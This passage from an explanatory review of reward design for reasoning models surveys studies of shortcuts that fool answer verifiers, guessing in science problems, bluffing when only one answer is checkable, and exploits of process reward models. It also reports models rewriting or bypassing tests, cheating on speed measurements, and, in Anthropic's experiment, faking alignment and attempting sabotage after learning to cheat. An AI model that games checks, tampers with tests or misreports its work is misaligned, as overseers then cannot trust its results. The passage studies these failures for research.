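| GPT-5 nano | 3% | 184 | 368 |
| Olmo 3.1 32B | 2% | 7 | 13 |
| Olmo 3 32B | 2% | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4o | 1% | 0 | 0 |

Helff and colleagues describe shortcuts as specific to models trained with outcome rewards from a verifier, but their comparison between models supports a weaker claim. They had to assume how OpenAI trained its models. Two Olmo 3 models that had this training took no shortcuts, and Olmo 3.1, which had more of it, took a few.

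Their training experiment is much stronger evidence. They trained two copies of a 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model on the train problems for about 500 steps, rewarding one using the ordinary verifier and the other using the version that renames the trains. Everything else was the same. The maximum reward was 10.

For about the first 250 steps, the copy trained on the ordinary verifier scored about equally well on both checks. Then its score on the ordinary check kept rising while its score on the stricter one levelled off, leaving a gap of about 3.5 points by the end. The copy trained on the stricter verifier never developed a noticeable gap.

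In *The Paradox of Outcome Optimization*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue on theoretical grounds that outcome rewards favour a shortcut if it predicts the reward as well as real reasoning does and is much easier to learn. Most of this conclusion follows directly from the assumptions. The train experiment adds an actual case in which a model learned a shortcut that earned the reward, and changing the verifier prevented this.

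### Guessing and checking in science problems

A verifier that checks answers against the correct one can also reward a lucky or well-informed guess. In *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (August 2026), Ren, Zhai and colleagues examined how eleven models reached their answers to problems in mathematics, physics and chemistry. They looked for "solution hacking", in which a model replaces an essential step with a guess, a search or an unsupported assertion.

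In one chemistry problem, the model had to identify a thallium salt. It recalled thallium sulphate, confirmed that this contains 81% metal by mass, as the question required, and stopped without calculating the percentages for two obvious alternatives, thallium carbonate (87%) and thallium nitrate (77%). Another model had to derive the shape of a hanging elastic rope. Partway through, it cited "time constraints", recalled that the shape was a parabola and added a two-line justification.

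Such solutions made up 2.2% of the solutions to easy textbook problems, 28.3% for competition problems and 37.4% for Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult questions. Among answers marked correct on the two harder levels, the share ranged from 8.2% for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 44.1% for GPT-4.1.

Some of these verdicts are debatable. In the paper's main mathematical example, the model had to find six consecutive primes whose product was a given 32-digit number. It took the sixth root, about 200,162, and tested nearby numbers until a set of six matched. Ren and colleagues count this as a hack because the model searched instead of using number theory. But a number has only one factorisation into primes, so six primes with the right product must be the correct answer.

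A panel of three language models made most of the judgements. On 300 solutions labelled by specialists, the panel missed 39% of the hacks and wrongly flagged 17% of the sound solutions. Ren and colleagues conclude that the hacking rates they report are lower bounds. But with the panel's error rates, false alarms would outnumber misses wherever fewer than about 30% of solutions were hacks, so the conclusion is doubtful for the models with the lowest hacking rates. The panel evidently made fewer false alarms on easy problems, where it flagged almost nothing.

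Ren and colleagues also told three models that guesses would not count and that they could decline to answer. Under the strictest version of these instructions, accuracy on hard problems fell from 41.5% to 33.3%, and the models declined 22.5% of the questions. The share of answers that were both correct and properly derived fell less, from 34.7% to 31.3%. More than half of the drop in accuracy therefore came from losing correct answers reached through shortcuts, but the instructions also discouraged the models from answering some problems they could have solved.

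Ren and colleagues conjecture, "without claiming causality", that models guess because of how they are rewarded. A model rewarded for correct final answers gets more reward by guessing and checking than by giving up, and its reward is the same whether it derived the answer or guessed it. This is plausible, but they did not train any models to test it, and some of their results fit it poorly. GPT-4.1, which OpenAI did not release as a reasoning model, guessed the most. Newer versions of GPT and Gemini guessed less than older ones, while Claude Opus 4.8 guessed more than its predecessor.

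The form of the answer also seems to matter. The rate was 42% on the mathematics questions in Humanity's Last Exam but 16% on PHYBench, a difficult set of physics problems whose answers are formulas. A whole number or the name of a compound is easier to guess and check than a formula. A designer could therefore discourage guessing by asking for answers that are hard to guess, which strengthens the verifier without rewarding any of the steps.

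### Paying for a claim that no test can confirm

Sometimes only one of two possible answers can be checked. For example, tests can show that a program is faulty, but passing them does not prove it correct. In *Honesty Is a Race*, Bottman and Oblomkov (2026) studied when rewarding the answer that cannot be checked teaches a model to bluff.

In one task, the model reads a short Python function. It can answer "correct", which always earns a reward of b, or "buggy" with an example of an input on which the function fails, which earns r if a program confirms the failure. When the function is faulty, answering "correct" is a bluff. If the model's examples work with probability p, an honest answer earns pr on average, so bluffing earns more whenever b is greater than pr.

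One model initially found a working example in 73.5% of its attempts. If the reward is 1 for either a working example or a bluff, the model averages 0.735 by being honest and 1 by bluffing. Honesty gives a higher average reward only if r, the reward for a working example, is more than about 1.36 times b, the reward for a bluff.

This comparison predicted the results well on code, logic puzzles and school mathematics problems where the model could answer "I don't know". Honesty ended above 20% in every run with pr above b. Bottman and Oblomkov call 20% or less collapse. They use "honesty" to mean only giving the right kind of answer, so a model that called a faulty function buggy counted as honest even if its example failed.

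Slightly below the threshold, a model can recover its honesty by improving at the task. In the logic puzzles, the model had to decide whether a statement followed from some facts and rules, and to justify a negative answer. With pr at 95% of b, honesty fell in all four runs and then recovered to between 68% and 85%, because the model's justifications became more reliable. In four comparison runs, honest answers earned r at random, at a rate equal to the model's initial success rate. The average reward was the same at the start, but better justifications did not increase it, and honesty collapsed in all four runs.

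Making r very large caused the opposite mistake. After training with pr at three times b, two code models recognised only 45% and 52% of correct programs as correct, down from 80% and 74%. Training on faulty programs had pushed them towards answering "buggy" in general. This did not happen when pr was twice b. Although the reward has just two numbers to set, only a limited range of ratios between them worked, as with the four numbers in Hungry Thirsty.

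Bottman and Oblomkov suggest starting with a generous r and reducing it once the model has improved. On the harder logic puzzles, three runs that began with a phase rewarding only valid justifications stayed at least 67% honest under the less generous reward that followed. Three runs that had the less generous reward from the start fell to between 4% and 15% honest, and ended between 20% and 47%.

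The models that bluffed on the easier puzzles could still tell true statements from false ones. A simple classifier, fitted to their internal activity before the reinforcement learning, still separated the two almost perfectly afterwards. All the models in the study were small, with at most 3.8 billion parameters, and the researchers ran each code setting only once. They also deliberately rewarded an unchecked claim to study the effect.

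### Models that interfere with the tests

When a model works on a whole software project, it may be able to change the tests that determine its reward. Models have rewritten or bypassed tests, and written programs that return the expected results for the tested cases without solving the general problem. The 2025 essay *Reward hacking is becoming more sophisticated and deliberate in frontier LLMs* collects cases involving models from OpenAI, Anthropic and other developers.

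METR, which evaluates AI models, found attempts at reward hacking in 1% to 2% of the tasks it gave OpenAI's o3 before the model's release in 2025. These included cheating on measurements of how fast a program ran, as well as on tests of whether it worked. Such a low rate could still matter if it occurred during training. DeepSeek-R1-Zero generated about 5.3 million answers during training, so cheating in 1% of them would have created about 53,000 chances to reinforce the behaviour.

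According to the essay, many of the cases came after the model had tried and failed to do the task normally. The essay hypothesizes that reinforcement learning may make models more persistent and more willing to try unlikely approaches, which helps them solve hard problems but also helps them find ways to cheat. It also gives a simpler explanation, that more capable models can carry out more complicated cheats.

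Learning to cheat on tests can also change how a model behaves elsewhere. In November 2025, researchers at Anthropic reported that they had given a model information about ways to cheat, then trained it on programming tasks from the company's own training. The model learned to cheat, but it also began to cooperate with malicious users, pretend to share its developers' aims and attempt sabotage, none of which the training had rewarded.

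Ordinary safety training made the model behave well in conversation but not when it worked as an agent. Training instructions that presented cheating as acceptable worked better. The model still learned to cheat, but it did not develop the wider bad behaviour. That behaviour therefore seems to depend on whether the model understands cheating to be forbidden when it learns to cheat. Because the researchers supplied the information about cheating, the experiment shows what can happen after a model learns to cheat, not how often a model would learn it unaided.

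### Rare rewards and weak verifiers

The train experiment directly tests the claim by Yang and colleagues that sparse rewards are harder to hack, since both copies of Olmo received one score per answer for the same task. One learned to cheat and the other did not, so a sparse reward alone did not prevent cheating. The outcome depended on whether the verifier could distinguish a rule from a list.

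For tasks such as writing, where no program can check the answer, DeepSeek trained a reward model, a neural network that scores answers according to human preferences. This score also arrives once per answer, but long training against it led to reward hacking. DeepSeek therefore used preference rewards only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps of R1's final stage. For mathematics and code, it scored answers with fixed rules.

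A weak verifier is more dangerous when success is rare. Helff and colleagues found 40 shortcuts in the ten easier levels and 458 in the ten harder ones, across all the models they tested. Training may reinforce shortcuts most on hard problems partly because GRPO's formula gives a shortcut the largest advantage when no honest answer passes. Suppose one of 16 answers passes by a shortcut and the other 15 fail. The shortcut then has an advantage of 3.87. If eight of the other answers had passed honestly, its advantage would have been only 0.88, the same as that of each honest answer.

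If the verifier had rejected the shortcut, all 16 attempts in the same group would have failed and the model would have learned nothing from them, wasting the computing time. The bluffing models show that rewards don't have to be rare to produce unwanted behaviour either. "Correct" earned its reward every time, and the ease of earning it encouraged bluffing.

Mixed languages and empty reasoning have a different cause. DeepSeek-R1-Zero's reward covered only the answer and its format, so the model could have switched between English and Chinese even if it had solved half its problems from the start and its verifier had never made a mistake.

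## Language models rewarded for their reasoning steps

A process reward, unlike an outcome reward, scores each step of a model's reasoning, so a bad step can lower the reward even when the answer is right. These scores are useful for picking the best of many finished solutions but have been less reliable as training rewards. Some models trained on them learned to reply "Happy Birthday" or to plan without ever solving the problem.

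### Who scores the steps

The programs that check final answers can't check whether a step in an argument follows from the one before. Developers therefore train a neural network, called a process reward model, that takes the question and the solution so far and scores the latest step, often by estimating the probability that it is correct. Training this model requires many labelled steps.

The first labels came from people. *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision* (2024) describes this method as difficult to scale because it takes experts. The usual automatic method has a language model finish the solution several times from a given step and counts how often it reaches the right answer. If two of three attempts succeed, the step scores 0.67. The survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025)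 describes a faster way to find the first error, by binary search. In a 16-step solution, the model first continues from the end of step 8. If no attempt succeeds, the first error is probably in the first half, and otherwise in the second. Halving the range each time takes four rounds instead of sixteen.

Labels of this kind measure the chance of success from a given step, not whether the step is correct. A model may repair a wrong step later, so the wrong step gets a high score. It may also fail to finish a hard problem from a correct step, which then gets 0. Yang and colleagues cite a study that found these labels were often worse than human ones.

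Some developers have a stronger model label the steps, or use a judge that writes a critique before scoring. Learning step scores from the correctness of final answers alone takes the fewest resources, but *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that such scores often fail to locate the mistake.

Developers can use the scores without changing the model, by having it write many solutions and keeping the one with the best scores. They can also train the model to imitate the solutions they keep, or use each score directly as a reward in reinforcement learning. The scorer's mistakes matter more in training, because training reinforces whatever the scorer overrates. When developers only select among solutions, the model produces overrated ones by accident.

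### Early comparisons with outcome rewards

*Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) made the first thorough comparison of the two kinds of feedback, using a 70-billion-parameter model and school word problems. Annotators marked the first major mistake in each of 1,560 solutions. Every step before it counted as correct and every later one as incorrect. The researchers used these labels to train a process reward model, which scored 96 candidates from the language model for each next step. They kept the highest-scoring candidate and continued from there, then trained the language model to imitate the finished solutions.

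The table shows how often the final answer was wrong, and how often a solution with the right answer contained a faulty step. In every case the model wrote 96 solutions, and either a majority vote or a reward model chose one. An outcome reward model estimates the chance that the final answer is right.

| Training | Choice of solution | Wrong answers | Faulty reasoning behind right answers |
|---|---|---|---|
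| Final-answer reward | Majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Imitating human solutions | Majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Final-answer reward | Outcome reward model | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Imitation | Outcome reward model | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Imitation | Process reward model | 14.1% | 3.5% |
| Imitation, then final-answer reward | Outcome reward model | 14.2% | 3.7% |
| Imitation, then outcome reward model | Outcome reward model | 12.7% | 3.4% |
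| Imitation, then process reward model | Process reward model | 12.9% | 3.8% |

The models in the first two rows gave nearly the same share of wrong answers, but the one trained only on final answers reasoned badly more often. In one problem, a man uses six face masks a day, and the model had to work out how many he uses every two days. It wrote that "there are 2 days in a day", multiplied six by two and got the right answer, 12.

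Uesato and colleagues conclude that sound reasoning requires feedback on the process, or a reward model that imitates such feedback. But most of the improvement in their results came from imitating human solutions and choosing among many attempts. The last three rows use different rewards for reinforcement learning, yet have almost identical rates of faulty reasoning. Each rate comes from 200 solutions, so a gap of 0.4 points amounts to less than one solution.

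One reason for the similarity may be that the outcome reward model had learned to check steps. It agreed with 85% of the human step labels, but with only 77% of the final-answer labels it had been trained on. Uesato and colleagues caution that this result may be specific to mathematics, where wrong steps rarely lead to right answers.

In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) at OpenAI repeated the comparison with harder problems and far more labels. They collected about 800,000 step labels on 75,000 solutions. They mostly showed annotators wrong solutions that the current process reward model had rated highly, because those were the most informative, and estimated that this made each label about 2.6 times as useful. Annotators stopped at the first wrong step, so their labels gave no more information than a final-answer check for correct solutions, and added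 only the location of the first error for incorrect ones.

The process reward model chose one of 1,860 solutions to each of 500 test problems, and 78.2% of its choices had the right answer. On 234 newer questions from physics, chemistry, calculus and competition mathematics, with 100 solutions each, it chose a right answer 72.9% of the time. An outcome reward model scored 63.8% and a majority vote 61.3%. The two reward models were trained on different solutions, so the researchers also trained small models on identical solutions, which the large process reward model labelled in place of the annotators. The small models trained on step labels did better than those trained on outcome labels at every amount of data.

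Lightman and colleagues argued that process supervision is also safer, because it directly rewards reasoning that people endorse. They did not test this by using the scores to train the model that wrote the solutions.

Automatic labels have since largely replaced human ones, and outcome rewards have proved much stronger than these comparisons suggested. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, trained without step scores, solved 95.9% of the same 500 problems with one attempt at each.

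### Ten mediocre steps against three good ones

Comparing whole solutions requires combining each solution's step scores into one number. Suppose one solution has ten mediocre steps that score 0.6 each, and another has three good steps that score 0.95 each.

| Way of combining the scores | Ten steps at 0.6 | Three steps at 0.95 |
|---|---|---|
| Sum | 6.0 | 2.85 |
| Product | 0.006 | 0.86 |
| Lowest score | 0.6 | 0.95 |

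Lightman and colleagues scored each solution by multiplying its step scores together. The product is the probability that every step is correct, if the steps are independent, and it slightly favours short solutions. Using the lowest step score instead worked almost as well, giving 77.6% right answers rather than 78.2%. But reinforcement learning normally maximises the sum of rewards, which can favour many mediocre steps over a few good ones. A model can then raise its return by writing more steps, much as the bicycle could by riding more laps.

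Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Summation*, blame this mismatch for most of the trouble with process rewards. In their experiments, the process reward model gave high scores to opening steps that planned the solution and negative scores to mistakes in carrying it out. Suppose a solution has three planning steps at 0.9 each, then two wrong steps at −0.5 and −0.3. Training judges each step by the sum of its own score and all later ones:

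| Step | Score | Sum from here on | Lowest-score rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan 1 | 0.9 | 1.9 | −0.5 |
| Plan 2 | 0.9 | 1.0 | −0.5 |
| Plan 3 | 0.9 | 0.1 | −0.5 |
| Wrong step 1 | −0.5 | −0.8 | −0.5 |
| Wrong step 2 | −0.3 | −0.3 | 0 |

If we ignore the comparison with other solutions, summing the step scores makes the planning steps more likely and the attempts to solve the problem less likely. A model that stops after planning raises its total from 1.9 to 2.7. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) calls this a structural bias, because a few high scores can make up for wrong steps.

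As a remedy, Cheng and colleagues propose judging a solution by its weakest step. Every step up to and including that one receives the weakest step's score, and later steps receive nothing. In practice, they take a weighted average of the scores, where the weight of each score r is proportional to exp(−r/0.1). For scores of 0.95, 0.95 and 0.6, the result is 0.62, close to the lowest score. The rest of the training program can stay as it is.

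They trained a process reward model on OpenAI's labels and used it to train three small language models on about 8,000 mathematics problems. With summed scores, training collapsed after 25 steps. By step 80, one model's average on five mathematics tests had dropped to about 30%, below the 39.5% it had scored before training. With the lowest-score rule, training stayed stable for more than 200 steps. The table compares average scores under that rule with those from training on final answers alone.

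| Model | Before training | Final answers only | Step scores only | Step scores, plus answers for a tenth of the problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 38.6% | 43.8% | 45.6% | 47.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 39.5% | 48.3% | 49.3% | 53.3% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 33.5% | 40.6% | 40.3% | 43.3% |

Models rewarded with step scores also reached the same accuracy on one test in about 30% of the training steps needed by models rewarded for final answers. This is the best argument for a dense reward here, although the figure doesn't include the human labelling or the work of training and running the scorer.

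The differences in final accuracy are less convincing. The mixed reward's average of 53.3% is higher than the others almost entirely because of one 40-problem test, on which it scored 82.5% and the other two scored 60%. On the remaining four tests, the three rewards averaged between 45.3% and 46.0%. All the figures come from the best saved version of each model, so they leave out any later decline.

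### How models exploited the step scores

Later, around training step 270, the model trained only on step scores under the lowest-score rule began to earn higher scores while getting far fewer answers right. It had learned to write "Thank you.", "Happy Birthday." or nothing. The process reward model reads from left to right, so its scores for these words could not take into account that no solution followed. Cheng and colleagues saw this in every run that used step scores alone.

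The lowest-score rule limits how much a model can gain by padding, but it does not penalise leaving things out. A reply with no mathematics contains no mathematical errors that could lower its score. In the five-step example, stopping after the plan raises the lowest score from −0.5 to 0.9. Training therefore needs some other incentive for finishing the solution, which is why checked answers for a tenth of the problems helped keep it stable.

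The model also exploited how the program compared solutions. In one version, the program subtracted the average step score of the other solutions once for each step. When two solutions had the same total score, the one with more steps lost more, so the model learned to write its whole solution as a single enormous step, which defeated the purpose of scoring steps. The model could do this because it decided where each step ended.

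In another run, which combined answer checking with doubled step scores, the model began to produce very long, repetitive solutions that still ended in the right answer, so the verifier accepted them. The process reward model, whose training data contained no such text, did not penalize them either. Accuracy collapsed within five training steps. Withholding the reward from solutions that a program flagged as repetitive helped little, because the model learned to repeat itself in ways the program did not detect.

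### Why DeepSeek used no process rewards

DeepSeek tried process rewards early in its work on R1 and gave them up. *DeepSeek-R1* gives three reasons. First, it is hard to define a step in general reasoning. Second, it is hard to tell whether an intermediate step is correct, because automatic labels may be poor and human labels don't scale. Third, a learned scorer inevitably leads to reward hacking, and retraining it takes more computing and complicates the training process. DeepSeek adds that its failure does not show that process rewards can't work.

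The experiments by Cheng and colleagues support all three reasons, even though the researchers were trying to make process rewards work. The single enormous step is a problem with how a step is defined, the scorer needed 800,000 human labels, and the model eventually exploited step scores whenever they were its only reward. But the lowest-score rule delayed the exploitation long enough to produce a good model. DeepSeek's third reason also applies to any learned scorer, including one that scores only the finished answer.

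Liu and colleagues later concluded that process reward models are often better than outcome reward models for choosing among solutions when reliable step scores are available. They found the advantage less clear in reinforcement learning, where outcome rewards sometimes did better and severe reward hacking occurred under process rewards.

Step scores have limits even when used for selection. *Limits of PRM-Guided Tree Search for Mathematical Reasoning with LLMs* (2025) tested searches that use the scores to decide which partial solutions to extend. The searches used considerably more computation than writing several complete solutions and picking the best, and were no more accurate. The scores became less reliable deeper into the reasoning and on unfamiliar kinds of mathematics, where step-by-step guidance would be most useful.

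### Miracle steps

Judging the reasoning can be worthwhile even without scoring each step. In *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025) studied solutions that reach the right answer by invalid reasoning, then trained a model with a marking scheme for the whole solution.

Mang and colleagues began with Qwen3-4B, a small model trained on final answers only. One problem required it to find every pair of functions that satisfied an equation. After two wrong guesses, it wrote down the correct pair without deriving it, checked the case n = 1, and stated that there were no others. They call such an unexplained jump to the right result a miracle step. Annotators sorted the faults they found into six types.

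| Fault | Example | Cases |
|---|---|---|
| Unchecked condition | Divides by x without checking that x is not zero | 34 |
| Numerical coincidence | Cancels the 6s in 16/64 to get 1/4 | 22 |
| Rule from a few cases | Tests n = 1, 2 and 3, then claims the rule for every n | 21 |
| Miracle step | Writes the correct x = 1003 after confused working | 21 |
| Unproved assumption | Assumes that a triangle is equilateral, which happens to be right | 18 |
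| Error that does not matter | Finds −5 instead of 5 when the question asks for the absolute value | 15 |

These faults are not equally serious. A teacher might take off one mark for the unchecked division but give none for the cancelled 6s.

To see where the miracle steps came from, Mang and colleagues made the model answer without reasoning and collected its 64 most likely answers. Across four sets of problems, these included the right answer for 33% to 73% of the problems. In one of those sets, every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so 64 random guesses would include the right one 6.4% of the time. The model's 64 answers included the right one for 83% of the problems where it had used a miracle step and 63% of those where its solution had other faults. The researchers think the model had probably memorised many answers from its original training text, though they acknowledge that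 the evidence is only a correlation.

Larger models had the same faults. The researchers tested them on 32 problems, chosen because the small model had used invalid reasoning every time it got them right. GPT-5 answered 29 correctly, 4 of them by invalid reasoning, and o4-mini answered 25 correctly, 12 of them by invalid reasoning. Because of this selection, the rates are a poor guide to how often the models reason invalidly on ordinary questions. Newer models have since replaced all the models they tested.

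### Marking the whole solution

For each training problem, Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote a rubric listing what a sound solution must do, such as check conditions or link each step to the next. The rubric had to allow any valid method. A second small model learned to use the rubrics to mark each solution from 0 to 10. Mang and colleagues then trained two copies of the same 4-billion-parameter model for 200 steps on about 9,000 problems, rewarding one for right answers and the other according to the rubric mark.

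They tested both on a competition with 30 problems, allowing 1,024 attempts at each. The standard score is the share of problems with at least one right answer. The verified score is the share with at least one attempt that has both a right answer and sound reasoning. The table gives these scores, then the number of faulty solutions of several types across their tests.

| | Rewarded for the answer | Rewarded by rubric |
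|---|---|---|
| Standard score | 57.9% | 83.9% |
| Verified score | 26.7% | 62.6% |
| Miracle steps | 175 | 50 |
| Unchecked conditions | 232 | 113 |
| Unproved assumptions | 213 | 167 |
| Errors that do not matter | 67 | 118 |

The model trained with rubrics did better even when graded only on its answers. Its harmless errors increased, which Mang and colleagues attribute to longer and more detailed solutions. They found no sign that the model was padding its solutions, because longer ones were less likely to pass verification (a correlation of −0.24). That check is weak, since harder problems tend to need longer solutions and the model also gets them wrong more often.

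Gemini wrote the rubrics, marked the examples the scorer learned from, and judged the verified scores at the end of the experiment. It was fairly accurate when compared with human experts (an F1 score of 0.90, where 1 is perfect) and no more lenient towards the model trained with rubrics. But the researchers could not separate the benefit of the rubrics from that of learning from a much stronger model.

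The small scorer was less accurate than Gemini. Its F1 score for spotting right answers with bad reasoning was 0.69, compared with 0.38 for an existing process reward model. About 18% of the right answers it gave full marks had invalid reasoning. A model could learn to exploit such mistakes, and 200 training steps may be too few to show whether it would. In Cheng and colleagues' experiments, the exploitation of step scores became obvious only around training step 270.

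A rubric mark is an elaborate reward that arrives once, like the cup robot's checklist. The answer reward in this comparison also arrived once, so the improvement is evidence for judging the reasoning as well as the answer, not for rewarding the model more often.

### Counting step scores only when the answer is right

Another way to prevent "Happy Birthday" is to count the step scores only if a verifier accepts the final answer. *VeriGate* (2026) uses a verifier to control step-level supervision because process reward models are trained on imperfect labels, and a language model trained directly on their scores can exploit their consistent errors.

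Suppose a solution's reward is the average of its step scores if its answer is right, and 0 otherwise. The response "Happy Birthday" then gets 0. A lucky guess with an average of 0.3 gets less than a proper derivation with an average of 0.9. When all 16 answers in a group are right, the step scores can still separate good solutions from poor ones.

If all 16 are wrong, however, they all earn 0, so the step scores don't help with problems the model can't yet solve. The cup robot's checklist had the same limitation when the designer withheld the other points until the cup was on the table.

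Giving credit up to the first error would help with those problems. A solution that goes wrong at step 6 of 8 could earn 5/8, or 0.625, and one that goes wrong immediately would earn 0. The labels collected by Uesato, Lightman and their colleagues fit this scheme, since both teams asked annotators to find the first mistake. But a model could earn more credit by delaying the mistake. Adding eight obvious steps to the beginning of the first solution would raise its score to 13/16, or 0.81.

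Lightman and colleagues saw a mild form of this without training on any reward. In the first phase of labelling, each solution continued from a step the annotator had accepted. Many solutions got stuck in long runs of steps that "said reasonable things but made frustratingly slow progress". The researchers later had annotators label complete solutions instead.

Potential-based shaping suggests a different fix, which is to reward each step only for the change it makes in the estimated chance of success. An obvious step that left the estimate unchanged would then get no reward. The total reward would depend on the last estimate, which would still have to come from something the model couldn't easily exploit, such as a verifier.

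### Approving one step at a time

In all these schemes, a reward for a later step can also reinforce an earlier one. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025), short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", removes that connection. It trains the model on each step's own reward alone, which amounts to setting the discount factor to 0. That reward includes an overseer's judgement of how useful the step will be later, so the model can still learn to plan, but only in ways that look sensible to the overseer.

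In a coding experiment, Gemini 1.5 Flash received a description of a programming task and first wrote ten tests for it. Another language model scored the tests on whether they were valid and correct, but not on whether they covered the whole task. Gemini then wrote a program and earned a reward based on the share of its own tests that the program passed.

Under ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to write tests that all had the same correct output, so a program that always returned that output would pass every test. The model earned high reward, but its programs did badly on a set of good tests that the researchers had kept back. With MONA, the model earned less reward and wrote better programs. Both methods used the same rewards, and the researchers ran each ten times.

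Suppose varied tests and trivial tests both score 0.9 for being correct, and the program then passes 60% of the varied tests or all of the trivial ones. Ordinary training credits the first step with 0.9 + 0.6 = 1.5 for varied tests and 0.9 + 1 = 1.9 for trivial ones. MONA credits it with 0.9 either way, so trivial tests have no advantage. Varied tests have no advantage either, so the good result presumably depended on the model already tending to write them.

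The ordinary training in this experiment also rewarded each step separately, but the model still cheated. As with the summed step scores, the problem arose because rewards for later steps counted towards earlier ones.

MONA does not prevent cheating within a single step. In the second step, the model could still write a program that stores the expected output for each test. Farquhar and colleagues consider this easier to detect than cheating that spans several steps. Scoring what a model writes while it reasons is also risky, because punishing unwanted thoughts can teach the model to hide them.

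MONA also limits a program's ability. An overseer would probably not have approved AlphaGo's move 37 before seeing where it led, so a program trained with MONA would have been unlikely to learn it. Farquhar and colleagues intend the method for future models whose plans people may be unable to check, and do not recommend it for the systems of 2025.

MONA also depends on where the approval comes from. In another experiment, the researchers had a fixed copy of the model continue from the step and based the approval on the copy's result. The model learned to write first steps that led the copy to the rewarded result, so cheating across steps came back. Automatic labels for process reward models usually come from the same kind of continuation, so a developer who wanted MONA's protection would have to score the steps some other way.
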